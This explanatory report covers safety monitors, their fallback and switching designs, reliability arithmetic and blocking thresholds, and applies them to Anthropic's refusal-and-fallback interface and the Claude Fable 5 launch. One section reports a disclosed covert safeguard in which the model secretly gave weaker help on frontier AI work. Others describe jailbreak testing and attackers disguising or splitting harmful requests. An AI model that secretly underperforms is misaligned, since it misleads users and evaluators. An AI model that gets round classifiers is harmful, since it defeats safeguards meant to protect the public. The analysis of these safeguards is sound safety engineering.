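A monitor that only checks commands cannot help when no command arrives. For example, a drone whose software gets stuck in a loop keeps flying in whatever direction it was going. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno therefore add a *timing enforcer*, a short verified program that issues a safe default command just before the deadline.

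Suppose that a drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. Engineers might give the component 90 milliseconds of processor time and reserve 10 for the enforcer. If the component finishes within 90 milliseconds, its command goes to the usual check. If it doesn't, the operating system pauses it and runs the enforcer, which tells the drone to hover. In general, the time budget is

B = C + E

where C is the longest that the component should take and E is the longest that the enforcer can take. The budget also protects other programs on the same processor, because a stuck component can't use up their time.

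The timing enforcer can meet a deadline in seconds because it produces an acceptable output itself, whereas Schneider's monitors can only halt a program.

The component may still finish its calculation later, using outdated sensor readings. A command to fly left, based on where the drone was 200 milliseconds ago, could take it over the geofence. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to discard late results, and de Niza and colleagues say the right choice depends on the application. Discarding them is the natural default if the component can recalculate from fresh readings.

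In experiments with a small drone, the check itself was the slow part. It ran the geofence rules through a general-purpose logic solver, which had no guaranteed time limit. When the solver was late, the timing enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the fence. A monitor can therefore need a time limit as much as the component it checks.

### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe but wasteful if the trouble is brief. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between an *unlatched* switch, which returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, and a *latched* one, which waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval.

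An unlatched switch can *chatter*, or flip rapidly back and forth. In the braking example, the vehicle needs 12 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Once the brakes take hold, the distance it needs shrinks faster than the distance it has left. The danger condition clears almost immediately, so the component gets control back and accelerates, and the monitor has to brake again. The vehicle stays safe, but the repeated braking is uncomfortable for passengers and wears the brakes.

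Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the component. The monitor can simulate the component for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary. Neither choice affects safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command afterwards.

Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, in *RADICS*, tested a combination of gap, prediction and waiting time on simulated traffic lights. A learned controller ran the lights, with a fixed timer as the backup. The monitor switched to the timer if the average speed of traffic fell below 4 m/s or a simulation predicted that it would. It switched back only if the measured and predicted speeds were both above 5 m/s and at least 60 seconds had passed. The researchers deliberately included a period of unusual traffic that they knew the learned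 controller handled badly:

| Controller | Average speed, whole run | Average speed, unusual traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.65 m/s | 5.90 m/s |
| Learned controller only | 5.53 m/s | 3.42 m/s |
| Switching on measured speed | 5.76 m/s | 4.66 m/s |
| Switching on measured and predicted speed | 5.94 m/s | 5.06 m/s |

Switching gave the best overall speed, although the timer alone would have been better during the unusual traffic. In that traffic, the version without predictions kept oscillating because the learned controller disrupted the flow each time the backup restored it. These results come from a preliminary test on a small grid of streets. The method suits only systems that deteriorate gradually, because the monitor acts on a measurement only after traffic has slowed.

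Another way to stop the oscillation is to correct the component before giving it control again. Phan and colleagues retrain the neural network while the backup is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, a simulator computes what each would have done, and the training penalises any that would have left the recoverable states. In a related pole-balancing experiment, they compared this penalty with training on the backup's replacement commands. Across 1,000 test runs, the networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command every time, and those trained with penalties never did. This is strong evidence for penalising the component's bad proposals, at least on this simple task.

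### A refused request in Anthropic's interface

Language-model services also hand over blocked requests, but the partner is usually another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works for programs that use its Claude models over the internet. For example, an application might send Claude Fable 5 a question about a software flaw, and a classifier that screens for misuse might block the question.

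The application receives a successful response with "refusal" as the stated reason for stopping. A separate field gives the category, here "cyber". The other named categories cover biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals have no category. The response also includes a human-readable explanation, but programs shouldn't rely on its wording, which can change.

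Ordinary monitoring software that counts errors does not detect refusals, because a refusal is not an error. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately, count the answers that fallback models supply, and set an alert for any difference between the two counts.

If an answer is blocked partway through, the application may already have received some of the text, which it should discard as incomplete. Half a set of instructions for repairing a server could be worse than none, and a program that checks only whether it has received text would accept the fragment as a complete answer.

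The application can then send the request to another model, since the same one will usually refuse again. Developers can write the retry themselves, use Anthropic's software library, or ask Anthropic's servers to handle it within the original call. In the last case, they can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal category. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and the refusal stands. For example, when a request is refused because it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. This kind of refusal resembles an interface exception, where the caller should correct the request, while a cyber refusal is closer to a failure exception.

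If a fallback model answers, the response includes its name and a marker where the output switches from one model to the other. The marker records which model refused, which one took over and the category of the refusal. If the application receives the answer piece by piece, the first model's partial text stays and the second model continues from it. If the application receives the whole answer at once, the servers drop the partial text and the second model starts again. Any unfinished request by the first model to use one of the application's tools should be removed before the conversation continues.

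Later turns in the conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that would probably be refused again. In Simplex terms, this is a latched switch with a timed release, and it has a similar drawback in that harmless follow-up questions also go to the fallback model. No model refused these later turns, so the answers have no handover marker and the application has to read the model's name in each response. It must also be ready for the original model to return at any time, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing.

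The handover can also fail. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic's servers skip it and return the original refusal, along with a suggested model to contact directly. Developers who expect many refusals therefore need enough capacity on the fallback model as well. The automatic retry covers only classifier refusals. If the first model is overloaded, the application receives an ordinary error, so developers who want protection against outages have to build it separately.

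Engineers trust a Simplex backup controller because somebody has verified it, but nobody has verified that a fallback model answers correctly or safely. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a request blocked for a stronger model may be allowed for a less capable one. If the fallback model also refuses, the request goes to the next model on the list. If every model refuses, the application gets the last refusal.

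The protocol varies among newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 sends refusals in the same form but has no server-side fallback, so developers have to arrange the retry themselves. Server-side fallback is also unavailable for large batches of requests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

One of Fable 5's safeguards originally gave no signal. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, a paragraph in its 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would deliberately, and without telling users, give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology, however, went openly to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company estimated the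 hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

AI researchers reacted angrily within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Other critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and programs would receive a reason for the refusal.

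Anthropic explained both decisions in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic believed a hidden safeguard could be narrower, letting it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It then decided this was "the wrong tradeoff" because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

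The argument about probing has some force, because an attacker learns from every explicit refusal that the attempt failed and, from the category, which safeguard was responsible. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be. But a determined attacker can do that by comparing answers from several models or running the code Fable supplies. An innocent user is less likely to check, and a user who doesn't know the answer was made worse has no reason to try another model. A researcher measuring how well Fable writes training software would also record the safeguard's effect as a weakness of the model.

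The 0.03 percent figure understates this harm, because the affected requests were concentrated among people who build AI systems. Once they knew about the policy, they had reason to suspect any disappointing answer in their field, including answers the safeguard had not affected. An explicit signal would have let them trust the unmarked answers more.

Anthropic now also tries to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards by charging for some refusals that arrive before any output. Most such refusals are free, but the company bills for those concerning biology, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. It chose these categories because it had measured low volumes of false positives in them as of September 2026. In June, it had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the newly visible safeguard. The low volume three months later is encouraging,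 although it may partly reflect how few requests the category covers.

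## How much reliability a monitor adds

An unacceptable output gets past a monitor only when the component and the monitor fail on the same demand. Multiplying their failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to fail where the component fails than anywhere else. Bloomfield and Rushby call the argument from multiplying the rates simplistic. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, they would fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent.

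*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to several layers of defence around a generative model. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through one in a thousand. According to the text, the result needs correcting where the layers do not fail independently.

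### Hard cases

Some demands are harder than others, and one that is too hard for the component is likely to be too hard for the monitor too. Suppose that 1,000 demands in every million are hard, and that the component and the monitor each fail on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each then fails 100 times in a million, or once in 10,000. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both fail on a hundredth of those demands, or ten times in a million. That is a thousand times the rate we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. The monitor is still worth having because it cuts the failure rate tenfold, but this is far less than the 10,000-fold improvement that multiplication would give.

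Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two systems A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A(x) is the chance that a system developed like A fails on demand x. The covariance measures how far the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. In the example it is almost ten in a million, much larger than the product. The covariance would be negative if A's hard demands were easy for B, and the pair's failure probability would then be lower than the product. Engineers therefore try to make a monitor work differently from the component, for instance by giving it other sensors.

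Experience with such *diversity* is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much reliability a new system would gain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite experiments in which combining separately developed versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Airbus airliners have long used diverse flight-control software, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure where it was in use.

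Bloomfield and Rushby give a San Francisco accident as an example of a hard case. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation, so two perception systems trained by different teams could both have misread it. They add that such cases do not seem to run out as engineers collect more of them.

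### When the component changes

Engineers can account for cases that are hard for both the component and the monitor by measuring the monitor's detection coverage on the component's failures. The rate of missed failures is then the component's failure rate times one minus the coverage. This figure is correct for the component they tested but may be wrong for the next version.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed every crash with the monitor allowed to brake in the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the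 usual number of vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's detection coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version of the network drove better on its own, but the car as a whole crashed 18 percent more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. Combining the new network's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions, but the actual rate was 0.174.

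This car crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. In normal traffic the two versions with the monitor differed by only 4 percent, and both were much safer than the first version. Still, coverage has to be measured again whenever someone retrains the component, whereas the proof for a geofence still holds after retraining.

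### What testing can confirm

Running the whole system until the numbers are convincing would avoid these assumptions, but it takes far too long for rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. A 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is where the figure of about 115,000 years for an aircraft system comes from. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century. The tests must also present realistic demands in realistic proportions, and someone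 must judge every result correctly.

Testing for independence has the same limit. Engineers would have to watch the component and monitor handle 100 million demands without failing together to have even odds that they will do the same for the next 100 million. At one test a minute, that would take 190 years. Tests can reveal strong dependence much sooner. In the example with hard demands, the first joint failure would probably appear within a few months. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can gain modest confidence in independence this way, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in 100 million demands.

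A good record on earlier projects also leaves room for doubt. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed next time, after n successes in n attempts, at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for someone who starts with no opinion. If ten previous teams had all produced a monitor that failed almost independently, the next team would still have a 1 in 12 chance of not doing so.

Prior knowledge of the design can shorten the tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if inspection has made engineers 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure are enough to expect about 10n more. A new aircraft system might need 100,000 safe hours across a small fleet in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next, when more aircraft are flying. But this works only for a design that people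 can inspect and understand, which rules out a large neural network but not necessarily the monitor beside it.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby use this difference to justify a multiplication that does not assume that failures are independent. Their work extends an earlier note by Littlewood and grew out of the early-1990s assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the station's two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

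They call such a system *possibly perfect*. A perfect monitor never fails to act on a critical failure, however long it is in service. Assessors can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, but they can assign a probability p_B that it is not. If p_A is the probability that the component fails on a demand, the argument runs as follows:

1. The whole system fails only if the component fails and the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor would have acted.
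2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it fails every time the component does.
3. Perfection belongs to the monitor's design and is the same for every demand. Learning that the monitor is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the component will fail on the next demand.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

This product remains a valid bound even when some demands are hard, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails on all of them. Retraining the component changes p_A but not p_B, so the bound also avoids the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found. The drawback is that a small p_B is a much stronger claim than a low failure rate. A monitor that fails on one demand in a million is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A, the same as with no monitor.

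The product assumes that assessors know both numbers, and in practice they have only opinions about them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in later work on "quasi-perfect" systems, also start from this product, which deals with dependence between the failures but not between the opinions. If the component fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then they should trust the monitor less as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that both systems share some fault, and assume that the whole system always fails if they do:

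P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming there is no shared fault. Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 demands, the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the first two gives 1 in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to about 2 in 100,000, or one failure in 50,000 demands, which is 50 times better than the component alone.

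Improving both parts soon stops helping. If P_A and P_B both fall to 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in 100 million, but the total is still about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby chose this value of C to match a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about shared faults. They think the real probability could be as low as 1 in 10 million in a well-designed system, but the higher figure also has to allow for any remaining dependence between the assessors' opinions.

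Another method uses confidence levels and doesn't assume that the opinions are independent. Assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a phrase Littlewood and Rushby quote. If they are 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, though the remaining 15 percent is a large doubt for such a strong claim.

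The weakest part of the method is the estimate of p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for thoroughly verified software, but they acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A proof of correctness does not guarantee that the monitor will never fail, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests shows that the monitor is imperfect, and it then has to be replaced. No current test or inspection could support a claim that a learned classifier will never fail, so the method does not apply to the classifiers that screen a language model's answers.

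### A monitor that acts when it should not

A second system that can intervene can also intervene wrongly. In the reactor, either protection system can cause an unnecessary shutdown by itself, so adding one reduces missed failures but increases false blocks. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to the more usual arrangement, where the component runs continuously and the monitor raises an alarm that tells other systems to disregard it. They bound the two kinds of error separately:

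missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

false blocks per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B × P_B2

F_A is the component's failure rate. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures, and P_B2 is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. F_B is the rate at which it would raise false alarms if it were imperfect at avoiding them. M₁ and M₂ cover errors caused by anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor.

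Suppose the component fails once in 10,000 hours, P_B1 is 1 in 1,000, and shared sensors cause one missed failure in 100 million hours. The bound on missed failures is then 0.11 per million hours. If an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours and P_B2 is also 1 in 1,000, the bound on false blocks is one per million hours, leaving out M₂. False blocks could therefore be about nine times as common as missed failures. That rate of false blocks is acceptable if a false alarm only makes the pilots check the fuel, but not if it can cause a crash.

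A monitor can also follow its rule correctly and still do harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated implausible readings, including a roll faster than 40 degrees per second, as signs that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a low p_B is worth little when the rule is a poor indicator of the event that matters. How well a rule matches the event varies from one demand to another, so engineers have to treat the match as a question of reliability rather than perfection.

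In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel on a flight to London, although other tanks held plenty. The fuel computers had faults, and their commands never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had declared themselves failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and probably caused few false alarms.

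### Sharing a picture of the world

A self-driving car is a more serious example of sharing. Its perception system turns camera, radar and laser data into a *local model*, a picture of the road and everything on it, which its action system uses to choose what to do. Engineers can write a conventional program, called an *action guard*, that checks each planned movement against the local model, and they can verify that program thoroughly. But the local model may be wrong, and if it omits a pedestrian, the guard can't detect that a planned movement would hit them.

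In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, these errors belong in M₁. If the car would make a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours without a guard, and 1 in 100 of those moves results from faulty perception, then M₁ is one per 100,000 hours. Even a faultless action guard cannot bring the rate of dangerous moves below that.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. They call a system *assured* if there are good reasons to believe it will fail no more often than some stated limit. The table groups their designs by whether they include an assured guard, and keeps the original numbers.

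| Design | Guard | Picture that the guard uses | Assured overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | No |
| 3 | Action guard | The component's | No |
| 5 | Action guard | Its own, from a second learned perception system | No |
| 6 | Action guard | One shared picture, built by two learned perception systems | Weakly |
| 2 | Backup guard | Its own, without machine learning | Yes |
| 4 | Action guard and backup guard | The component's for the first, its own for the backup | Yes |
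| 7 | Action guard and backup guard | A shared picture from two learned systems for the first, its own for the backup | Yes |
| 8 | As in design 7, with several specialised backups | As in design 7, plus a detector that selects the backup | Yes |

Every design with "yes" in the last column has a conventionally engineered backup guard that builds its own simple picture of the situation without machine learning, such as radar-triggered emergency braking or a geofence that relies on satellite navigation. The "yes" applies only to dangers that the backup can detect and handle.

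Giving the action guard its own learned perception should make the car safer, but nobody can show by how much. The second perception system could be simpler than the first, since it only has to notice that something is there and keep a wide margin around it, without deciding whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian. But when the two perception systems disagree, the guard may stop the car for no reason. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that diverse systems in general probably increase safety significantly but add less to the confidence that engineers can justify.

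Combining two perception systems into one picture avoids disagreements between pictures but can introduce new errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown object, switching repeatedly as different sensors took priority. It never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car's method was particularly poor and that better ones are now in use, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

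Bloomfield and Rushby consider it more promising for the car to use its current picture to predict what the sensors will report next, and to treat a large prediction error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes from view, a slower, more careful process can assess whether a white truck has moved in front of that vehicle and add the truck to the picture, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. The picture would still be only weakly assured, so they would keep the backup guard.

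### Layers that spare the last one

A backup guard that has to work without learned perception tends to be crude. Nuclear power stations have the same difficulty with emergency shutdown, so they put a limitation system between the control system and the shutdown system.

The limitation system does not need strong assurance, because the safety case does not depend on it. Suppose the plant drifts ten times a year and engineers expect the limitation system to correct nine of the drifts, leaving one shutdown. If it corrects only seven, the plant shuts down three times. The two extra shutdowns cost money, but the plant remains safe as long as the shutdown system is reliable enough to handle all ten drifts.

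However, the middle layer may leave the last one with the hardest cases, as the better driver did in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues. Engineers should therefore be wary of multiplying the layers' success rates here too. A shutdown system that is very probably perfect can handle the hard cases as well as the easy ones, but one whose coverage was measured before the middle layer was added may do worse than expected.

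Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, propose a similar middle layer for a car approaching an object on the road. The main system classifies the object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could have detected an unidentified object earlier and changed lanes. Justifying this layer requires showing that it makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, which is far easier than showing that it keeps the car safe.

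Engineers have to design the layers together. The main system may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe but likely to trigger the emergency brakes, and then has to choose a less efficient one. The nuclear model also has limits outside control engineering. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds the model's general principles useful for advanced AI but says that many of its specific measures do not carry over, partly because AI systems can fail in much more varied ways than reactors.

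### Whether simple guards cover enough

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the case against their own approach. Emergency braking deals with forward collisions, but a study of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers sorted them into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Braking hard can also cause the car behind to crash into the one braking. A car can create danger without hitting anything, as robotaxis in San Francisco did when they got in the way of emergency crews. A guard that recognised all these situations would need machine learning, which nobody can assure.

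Part of their reply is that a guard may not need to recognise how a danger arose. In the last second before a crash, the only useful responses are essentially braking or swerving, so a small set of simple guards might be enough if engineers can show that the guards always choose the right one. The middle layer is meant to address a separate complaint, harsh or unnecessary braking, by acting earlier and more gently.

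Bloomfield and Rushby also propose giving each guard a narrower job. Radar with emergency braking suits dense traffic, while a highway guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed. A detector would identify the current situation and switch on the matching guard, which should reduce false alarms. The detector also needs assurance, since a mistake would leave the wrong guard active. In their report, they think it might work without machine learning, but in their shorter paper they say that it probably needs some, and that the task is simple enough for careful training to provide adequate assurance. This is a partial concession to the other side, because a learned component would then help decide whether the assured guard is active.

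The reply deals with harshness better than it deals with coverage. A middle layer can make the backup's interventions rare, but if no backup detects a danger, such as a blocked ambulance, the car still depends entirely on learned parts. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the coverage of a backup guard in a self-driving car needs careful justification. Where engineers cannot justify it, they can sometimes change the task. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track meets no pedestrians or other traffic, so it does not need a guard that can recognise them.

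## Choosing how much to block

When failures are rare, a monitor that catches nearly all of them can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Correct outputs outnumber failures so heavily that blocking even a tiny fraction of them can produce more false blocks than there are failures to catch. The right threshold therefore depends on how common failures are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

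### Rare failures and false blocks

Suppose a component receives a million demands and would produce an unacceptable output for 100 of them, the bad demands. A monitor catches 95 percent of the bad demands and falsely blocks 0.5 percent of the good ones. That makes 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 false ones, so some 98 percent of the blocks are false. If 10,000 of the demands are bad, about two blocks in three are correct:

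| | 100 bad demands | 10,000 bad demands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 95 | 9,500 |
| Missed failures | 5 | 500 |
| False blocks | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocks that are false | 98% | 34% |

Let π be the share of demands that are bad, d the detection coverage and f the share of good demands that the monitor blocks. Then:

share of blocks that are false = (1 − π)f / (πd + (1 − π)f)

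When π is very small, raising d hardly increases the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad demands, 98 percent of its blocks would still be wrong. Cutting f to 0.05 percent would leave 500 false blocks, or 84 percent of all blocks. For half the blocks to be correct, the monitor could block only about one good demand in 10,500.

The same arithmetic can make a monitor look far better in the laboratory than in service. On a test set of 1,000 bad and 1,000 good demands, this monitor would correctly block 950 of the bad demands and wrongly block only five of the good ones.

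A low rate of false blocks per request can also mean frequent interruptions for a busy user. If each harmless request has an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false block, a chat of ten requests has a 5 percent chance of at least one. A coding agent that makes 100 harmless requests in a session has a 39 percent chance.

### When a block is worth its cost

A high share of false blocks doesn't prove that a monitor is too strict, because a missed failure may cost far more than a false block. Let L be the cost of a missed failure, b the cost of a false block, and q the probability that the current demand is bad. Letting the demand through has an expected cost of q × L. If blocking a bad demand costs nothing, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q) × b. Blocking is cheaper when

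q × L > (1 − q) × b

Adding q × b to both sides gives q × (L + b) > b, so the enforcer should block when

q > b / (b + L)

If a missed failure costs $990 and a false block costs $10, the threshold is a 10/1,000, or 1 percent, chance of failure. The enforcer should then block even a demand that is 98 percent likely to be good.

For the monitor with 100 bad demands, the blocks prevent losses of 95 × L and cause losses of about 5,000 × b, so they are worthwhile if L is more than about 53 times b. With 10,000 bad demands, they are worthwhile if L is more than about half of b.

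But a monitor that is better than none may still have the wrong threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the blocked demands include 90 of the bad ones, while the other 4,095 include only five. A demand in the second group has about a 0.12 percent chance of being bad, well below the 1 percent threshold. Letting that group through would add five failures, at a cost of $4,950, but avoid 4,090 false blocks that cost $40,900.

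### How the partner changes the threshold

A good partner system lowers b, because the user still gets a useful answer after a false block. If a correct answer from the component is worth $10 to the user, a false block with no fallback costs $10. If the partner's answer is worth $9, the false block costs only $1, and the threshold for blocking falls from a 1 percent chance of a bad output to about 0.1 percent.

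The partner may also mishandle the bad demands that it receives. If this costs K on average, the expected cost of blocking becomes q × K + (1 − q) × b, and the rule changes to

q > b / (b + L − K)

With b at $1 and K at half of L, the threshold doubles to about 0.2 percent. If the partner does as much harm as the component would, blocking prevents no harm and the threshold rises to 100 percent. The ideal partner is nearly as useful as the component on good demands and much less dangerous on bad ones.

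### What the formula leaves out

The rule needs the probability that a request is harmful, and a classifier's score may not provide it. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and nine out of ten training requests that score 90 percent are harmful. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in real use, a request with the same score has about a 0.09 percent probability of being harmful. Developers who know only that the true share is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 can only narrow that probability to between 0.009 and 0.9 percent.

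L is even harder to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. If b is $1, raising L from $1,000 to $1 million lowers the threshold a thousandfold.

Adversaries can retry until a request passes, or divide harmful work into requests that are each acceptable on their own. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. In biology, a single request of this kind can look legitimate, so a rule that judges each request separately may pass them all.

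The formula also uses a fixed b, although a user's tenth false block in a week probably does more damage than the first. A pilot who switches off an irritating alarm loses its protection when it is needed. Users of an online model usually can't switch off its monitor, but they can leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, found that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards. If harmless users leave and attackers stay, bad demands make up a larger share of the remaining traffic, so the monitor's blocks look more accurate while the service becomes less useful.

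### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to make this choice in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Only selected organisations can use Mythos, because of its hacking abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests instead of Fable when they concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or were suspected of *distillation*, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers.

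Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. It argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal, which supports a lower blocking threshold when the partner system is good.

The biology safeguards were by far the broadest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company's tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere, and building a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Biologists were little worse off than they would have been under a delay, since they could use Opus either way, and people in other fields got a better model sooner.

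*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have a *safety margin*: the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A safety margin protects against both errors in the classifier's estimates and jailbreaks. Suppose the cost formula gives a threshold of 1 percent, but the developers block everything above 0.2 percent. An attacker disguises a dangerous request so that its estimated probability of harm falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. The enforcer still blocks the request, which would have passed at the 1 percent threshold. Even a successful disguise may unlock only requests whose original estimates were inside the margin, and these are very unlikely to be harmful. However, the enforcer also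 blocks every harmless request with an estimate between 0.2 and 1 percent.

Fable's strict settings resisted attack. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.

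### A bypass that led to more false blocks

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

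Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

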